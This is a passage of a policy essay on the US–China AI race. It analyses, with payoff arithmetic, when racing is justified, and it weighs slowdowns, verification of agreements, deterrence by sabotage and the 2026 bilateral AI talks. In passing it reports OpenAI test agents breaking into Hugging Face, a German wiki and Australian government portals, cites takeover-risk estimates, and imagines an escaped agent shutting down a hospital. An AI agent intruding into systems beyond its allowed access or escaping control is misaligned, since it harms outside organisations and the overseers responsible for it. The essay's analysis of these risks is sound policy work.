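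The difference between the two victories also has to be large to justify A's racing. If B's victory were worth 75 instead of 20, A should hold back even if B were certain to race. Restraint would be worth 63.75 (0.85 × 75). Racing would be worth 61.25, because it would double the risk for an even chance of a slightly better winner. Against such a rival, A should race only if B's victory is worth less than 70.

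### Who began, who is more careful and who knows more

If B began racing unprovoked, it probably has its own reasons to race, which is some evidence for premise 1, though it may still be willing to stop if A does. Blaming B also doesn't protect the people A's racing would endanger. B's racing doesn't give A the right to endanger them, just as a neighbour's lighting a bonfire next to a block of flats doesn't give you the right to light another.

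Each side could sincerely say that the other started the race, and there may have been no clear first move. Mateusz notes that a US House committee recommended in 2020 that the country focus on winning "the AI race", and a Chinese official could date the race from then. An American official could date it from China's efforts to copy American models and smuggle in American chips.

Greater care over safety supports premise 4 more directly, but racing makes a side less careful. A side that races because it is more cautious will therefore lose some of that caution, and it can't make its rival careful. Suppose that A's racing alone would bring a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and B's a 25 per cent risk. If these risks are independent, there is a 32.5 per cent chance of catastrophe when both race, and the outcome is worth 40.5. That is slightly worse than the 42 in the table, where the two were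 equally careless. A's greater care therefore does little to justify racing if A would draw a careless B into the race.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which rival is more careful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Chinese official could cite this as proof of American recklessness. An American could reply that the world knows the details because OpenAI and outside investigators published them, whereas silence from a Chinese laboratory might mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it.

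Better evidence about the rival helps a side's case only if it shows that the rival will race regardless. A government with excellent intelligence that its rival would stop cannot rely on premise 1. China may have better evidence than the United States, because it can read American laws, budgets and company announcements, while its own leaders decide in private. American advocates of racing have sometimes offered very little evidence. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

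### The leader can slow down

Only the side that is ahead can slow down for a while and still finish first. This option is missing from the table, where a side that holds back alone is certain to lose unless there is a catastrophe, and two racers are equally likely to win.

Suppose instead that A is ahead and would have an 80 per cent chance of winning if both raced. Developing carefully while B raced would lower A's chance of winning, but it would also cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 15 per cent. With the values in the table, A does better by developing carefully as long as it keeps at least a 61 per cent chance of winning. A leader can therefore have good reason to hold back even if its rival is certain to race and the rival's victory would be terrible.

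Being ahead thus weakens a side's case on premise 5, as it did for the United States in 1950. American advocates of racing often claim both that an American victory would be better and that the United States is ahead, but if it is ahead, it has less need to race. A country would have the strongest case that it alone is justified in racing if it were slightly behind, its victory would be far better than its rival's, and its rival were sure to keep racing.

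The leader's pace also affects the follower's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. They train their models on the output of American models, which is called distillation. They can also buy specialised training data months after American laboratories do, at a far lower price, and see which research ideas have already worked. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but IFP thinks distillation cuts this lead in half.

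If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. China would then be advancing at a third to two-thirds of its usual speed. The slowdown might not be immediate, because Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already public. Delaying new releases would affect them sooner. If American laboratories spent an extra six months testing each model before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it.

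Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. AI Futures Project gives an example in which a full-speed transition to AI that surpasses top experts has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In the same example, strict risk limits might cut this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about these figures, and a 40 per cent risk would still be appalling. But if anything like this is possible, racing at full speed fails premise 5, because a less dangerous course would also keep the lead.

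A slowdown could also protect the lead from theft. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that American companies are not on track to secure their systems against a foreign government and could use the extra time to do so.

Parrack thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. Extra chips speed up research more as AI systems become able to do more of it. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could then keep up with Chinese research using a fraction of its chips and devote the rest to safety, security and paying customers.

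This advantage could grow. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei will have 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But the advantage depends on export controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main safety laws under discussion when it was written would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8. It also cites a calculation that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold. It is hard to believe officials who say they oppose the laws to protect the lead but support the sales. The estimate for safety laws covers only modest rules about testing and disclosure, though, and a year's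 slowdown would reduce the lead much more.

### If the lead is too narrow

A leader that delays for longer than its lead will fall behind, unless the follower slows down too. Some estimates from 2026 suggest that the American lead is too short to allow much delay. Stanford University's annual AI Index said that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that, on the tasks it tested, the best Chinese models that anyone can download matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. David Sacks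 argued that recent Chinese progress showed the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation.

The gap looked narrower still in October, when Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores on one widely used test as 81.1 for DeepSeek's model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. The state newspaper China Daily also reported the 3 per cent gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), so Chinese readers were told that their country was close behind.

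Other estimates are less alarming for Americans. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an American government testing centre puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and says the gap is widening, although an independent index shows it holding steady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. On the index it cites, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower.

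The percentages vary so much partly because they come from different tests. When most good models score near the top of a test, even a much better model can score only a few points higher. Percentages are also a poor guide to how long a country can safely wait, because that depends on how quickly the scores are rising.

Estimates in months are more useful here, but they are also rough. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 explains that the size of the gap therefore depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a line drawn through them all. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months to Epoch's average, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

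Most of the estimates in months fall between four and nine. The United States could therefore probably test each new model for several extra weeks without losing its lead. A six-month halt would risk losing the lead if the true figure is near the lower end of the range, and a year's halt would preserve it only if China slowed down too. During a halt, the American government would also need to notice quickly if China was about to overtake it, since AI Futures Project relies on the United States speeding up again in time.

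How much room the United States has to slow down also depends on why its lead is narrow. Racing does little to widen the lead if China stays close mainly by copying, but the United States has less room to slow down if China is progressing mostly on its own. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst attributes China's progress to growing expertise and skill at getting the most out of available hardware. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies as well.

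Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut by 90 to 99 per cent the data that copiers can harvest, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow. But China's pace would depend less on America's, so each month of American delay would shrink the lead by more than it does now.

### Countries outside the race

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. They also got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales parks app. Parrack lists these among a series of incidents after which OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that people in countries outside the race already bear some of its risks.

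Like the Brazilian in the earlier example, people in such countries may see less difference between the two victories than the rivals do. Suppose a third country values A's victory at 70, a balance at 60 and B's victory at 50. If B is certain to race, this country gets 42 if A races and 42.5 if A holds back, so even then A's racing doesn't benefit it. If B would copy A, it gets 42 if A races and 58.8 if A holds back.

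Some differences between the rivals also matter more than others to countries outside the race. Indonesia's government, for example, has little reason to care who began the race, but it has good reason to care which developers test their systems properly. It also has good reason to ask the leader to slow down first, because the leader would give up less by doing so.

Outsiders are likely to judge the rivals' claims better than the rivals do, and they can also gather their own evidence. The British study compared Chinese models with the leading closed ones. So at least one government outside the contest, though a close American ally, can measure the gap without relying on Washington or Beijing.

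Judging the race doesn't give these countries control over it. Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, warns that countries outside the contest could have less say over the rules for AI if Washington and Beijing treat it mainly as a race for technological advantage. But some of these countries have leverage because they host data centres. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that one of them, Zhipu AI, delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips. Host governments could make safety testing a condition of use for both American and Chinese customers.

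They can also change what the two rivals argue about. In a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to come to the table after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", even if he is right. Falcucci would start from what everyone stands to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on limiting nuclear weapons. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledges that it didn't cover political leaders. His approach avoids the question of what each rival's victory would be worth, on which A and B may never agree, and starts instead from a catastrophe, whose value both can put at zero.

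## Agreements and inspections that could remove the reason to race

Even if Washington and Beijing never agree on whose victory would be better, they could act so that neither has a sound case for racing. For example, they could make promises that each can verify the other is keeping, or make a secret race too risky to attempt.

### Promises with a condition

A government can promise to slow down as long as its rival does too. This promise is meant to counter premise 1, that the rival will race whatever we do, by making the rival's best choice depend on ours. In an assurance game where each side will hold back once it is about 65 per cent sure that the other will, a believable promise may be enough to prevent a race.

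A promise not to race isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather race alone. But it can work if cheats are likely to get caught. In Case 1 of the earlier worked example, mutual restraint was worth 58.8 to each side, racing alone 85 and racing together 42. Suppose a country that catches its rival cheating starts racing at once and has lost no ground. A cheat then gets 42 if caught and 85 if not. Cheating is worse on average than keeping the promise if the chance of getting caught is above about 61 per cent, so inspectors could miss more than a third of violations and still deter an ambitious rival.

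The weak point is the assumption that the honest country has not fallen behind. If a cheat kept enough of its head start for cheating to be worth 60 even after discovery, no rate of detection would deter it. False alarms could also end the agreement. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and starts racing in response, the agreement has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

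### Signals that an aggressor would not send

A promise can't show that a government only wants security, because an aggressor can make the same promise just as easily. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a government can prove its intentions through costly signals, which are steps an aggressive government would be unwilling to take. One of his main cases is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Those tanks were far more important for invading Western Europe than for defending the Soviet Union.

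A gesture meant to win a rival's trust works much better if an aggressive government would lose more by making it than a frightened one would. In Case 2, each side gets 18 if both race. A frightened government that wins its rival's trust moves to mutual restraint, worth 58.8, and gains 40.8. An aggressive government that wins the same trust and then races alone gets 55, a gain of 37. If both kinds of government lost the same amount by making the gesture, that loss would have to be between 37 and 40.8 to deter only the aggressive one, and the frightened one would give up nearly everything it gained. Opening data centres to foreign engineers is a better gesture because it is a nuisance for a country with no secret programme but could ruin a country that has one.

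In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for rivals starting from almost no trust. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to respond in kind. If the rival responded, the next step could be larger. The side making the concessions would keep enough weapons to defend itself. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that August the two superpowers signed a treaty banning such tests. It is hard to say how much Kennedy's gesture contributed, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before and they had been discussing a ban for years.

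Amodei did something similar among AI companies with *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

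A government's concessions can give its rival less reason to race. They also provide evidence about premise 1, because a rival that responds to several real concessions by speeding up probably would have raced anyway. But a suspicious rival may see a concession as weakness or a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have. And if winning the race would bring permanent dominance, an aggressor might give up a great deal to gain trust and then betray it.

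### Inspecting chips and data centres

Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could therefore record each chip as it leaves the factory, check where it ends up, and monitor how the largest data centres use their chips.

The last step is the hardest, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, while the developer kept a full log of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and rerun parts of the logged training to check that it produced the same fingerprints. If 1 per cent of a country's chips had taken part in a secret run,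 a random sample of only 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

If a rival races only because it can't see what the other side is doing, inspection makes premise 1 false of that rival. By giving earlier warning, inspection can also make it false that no less dangerous course would do as well, which is premise 5. The country in the earlier example was six months from finishing its own system. With five months' warning instead of two, it would end up one month behind instead of four.

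But random sampling can't find chips that the inspectors don't know exist, and smugglers have already got advanced chips past American controls. Inspectors would also have to look abroad, because Chinese customers can rent computing power in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips in such data centres in November 2026. Neither government will want its rival's engineers near its military computers or its companies' secrets. Shavit's method is designed to limit what inspectors learn, but nobody has tried it on a rival state.

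Even advocates of racing have reason to support work on these methods, because a country that won the race would still need some form of inspection to know whether the loser had stopped.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to discourage racing that needs no agreement. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and finally bomb the data centre. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' situation.

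Katzke and Futerman predicted much the same attacks but treated them as a danger of racing, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the prospect of attack keeps the peace. If this deterrence works, it defeats premise 3, that our racing makes the rival much less likely to win, because a faster project only gets sabotaged sooner. It may also defeat premise 1, since the rival faces the same threat.

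However, sabotage has to be quite reliable to remove the reason to race. Suppose, in Case 1, that successful sabotage returns both sides to a balance worth 58.8, minus 10 for damage from the crisis. Racing alone is still the better choice unless sabotage is more than about 72 per cent likely to succeed. A more destructive crisis would lower that threshold, but it would also make the threat harder to believe, because the saboteur would suffer too.

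Each side also has to guess where the other's limit lies. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a training run that seems routine in California might look to officials in Beijing like a bid for dominance. Luban's objection to preventive war applies here, because a rule that lets states attack on such guesses gives each of them more to fear. States could protect themselves from sabotage by burying their data centres or spreading the work among many sites. If one state expected to be safe from sabotage soon, its rival would have a reason to strike before then.

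### Whether a government must make the offer

Premise 5 is hard to prove by argument, but a government can test part of it by offering to slow down if its rival does too, with inspections of both. It can keep developing AI at its usual pace while it waits for an answer. If the rival accepts and the inspections work, both avoid the race. If the rival refuses, the government can still race, and it will have better evidence for premise 1 to show its allies and the countries it endangers.

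A government that never makes the offer isn't entitled to claim premise 5, even if it happens to be right that the offer would have achieved nothing. It would be exposing billions of people to an extra risk of catastrophe based on a premise it could easily have checked but chose not to. The same applies to China if it uses the mirror argument without having made an offer of its own.

A government has a duty to find out whether its rival can be trusted to honor a mutual halt, but sometimes it already knows. Britain could fear a German bomb in 1942 without first proposing a halt to Hitler, because it already had overwhelming evidence that he would not keep his promises.

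Advocates of racing worry that a rival would accept the offer and then cheat. How much that matters depends mostly on how reliably inspectors catch cheating in time. In Case 2, holding back first was the better bet for Washington if there was more than about a 15 per cent chance that Beijing would follow. That figure assumed that a betrayed United States would get a payoff of 11. If it catches the cheating in time, it can join the race and get 18 instead. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats in time, a 2 per cent chance that China is honest is enough to make holding back first the better bet.

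These figures favour the agreement. If late discovery cut the value of the resumed race from 18 to 14, the United States would need about a 10 per cent chance that China is honest to justify the agreement. In Case 1, where a race is less dangerous and so less important to avoid, it would need 13 per cent even with timely discovery. But an advocate of racing who thinks the chance is lower than that is claiming to be nearly certain that China would cheat. The risk of exploitation is a better reason to insist on inspectors than to offer no agreement.

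A government may also make a fake offer, proposing terms that it expects its rival to refuse so that it can race and blame the other side. In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its atomic bombs only after a system of international inspection was working, and the Soviet Union proposed that all bombs be destroyed first, so each plan left the other side to take the risk.

An offer is a fair test of premise 5 if the government making it would consider accepting the same terms with the roles reversed. Amodei's proposal does badly by this standard because it combines a global slowdown with continued limits on chip sales to China. Americans would probably refuse a slowdown proposed by a China that controlled the world's chips and meant to keep withholding them. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, and Anthropic's own pledge to admit evaluators requires nothing of China. But if Beijing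 rejected his terms, that would be weak evidence of how it would respond to better ones.

### The talks of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Each side could take the talks as a sign of its own strength. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that he did not think there would be any such discussions if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) in July said instead that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead.

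Officials held the first session in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's state visit of 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

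*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the talks, which are almost identical except for the talks' name. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two countries agreed to discuss superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

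In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could be a step towards inspection, because two countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree how to measure them. But tests before release cover only the models that companies intend to release, so a government could avoid them by building a system in secret and not releasing it.

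The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met for an hour at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called there for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said at the summit that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

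The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the pledge is not in any written statement from the talks. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

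The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. As it approached, they still had to settle how the incident channel would work. None of the commitments they had announced by then limited how fast either country could develop AI, and neither announcement in September included an offer to slow down if the other did. According to the argument about premise 5, neither government could yet justifiably claim that no safer course was available.

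### Why the follower might refuse

Sceptics doubt that talks like these can lead to a slowdown. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The two governments have little trust to build on, because the United States tightened its chip controls in the week of a summit and China suspects that any slowdown is meant to contain it.

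A freeze would also keep the follower behind, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues a state far behind was harder to persuade to pause. The leader could make the offer more attractive by proposing a ceiling on ability that both countries may build up to but not exceed. If China is seven months behind when the United States reaches the ceiling, it can catch up in about seven months. The United States would then lose its lead, which Bessent wants to keep. An American who rejects a ceiling for that reason should admit that an agreement is available if the United States gives up its lead, rather than claim that none is possible.

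Software progress is a harder problem because inspectors can count chips but have no way to track researchers' ideas. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. Even if governments agreed on a limit for training runs and inspectors enforced it perfectly, governments would have to lower the limit to a ninth of its original level after two years just to hold capability steady. Inspectors could test finished models instead, but only if developers showed them every model.

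The software problem limits how long an agreement that relies on chips can work, but it doesn't make the agreement useless. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would give a country enough time to make its systems trustworthy. If he is right, an agreement that held for two years would give both countries that time without a race.

### Talks that slow nobody down

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du accept most of the sceptics' case but still argue for talks. They write that the United States doesn't have to trust China, share its best models or slow down to benefit from preventing AI accidents from spreading through shared software and supply chains. China benefits in the same way.

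An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think it was under attack unless Washington warned it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably cover this kind of accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

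This kind of cooperation may appeal to advocates of racing for two reasons. It reduces *r*, the extra risk of catastrophe that racing brings, and it therefore makes premise 4, that racing adds less danger than it averts, easier to satisfy. Critics who want to stop the race might worry that safer racing is easier to defend. But to oppose the cooperation for that reason, they would have to prefer more accidents to a weaker argument, and protecting the people those accidents would hurt is more important than keeping the argument strong.

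The channel could also change what governments believe about the danger. If two governments think they are in Case 1 and accident reports persuade them that they are in Case 2, each will become willing to hold back as long as the other does, without adopting the other's values. Reports that mostly described small failures that engineers fixed within a day could have the opposite effect.

Governments first have to hear about the accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Zhang and Du note that a company that discloses a failure makes everyone else safer but bears the burden itself, and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. The same is true of countries, so Washington might hesitate to tell Beijing that an American system had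 escaped control, especially if the warning revealed what the system could do.
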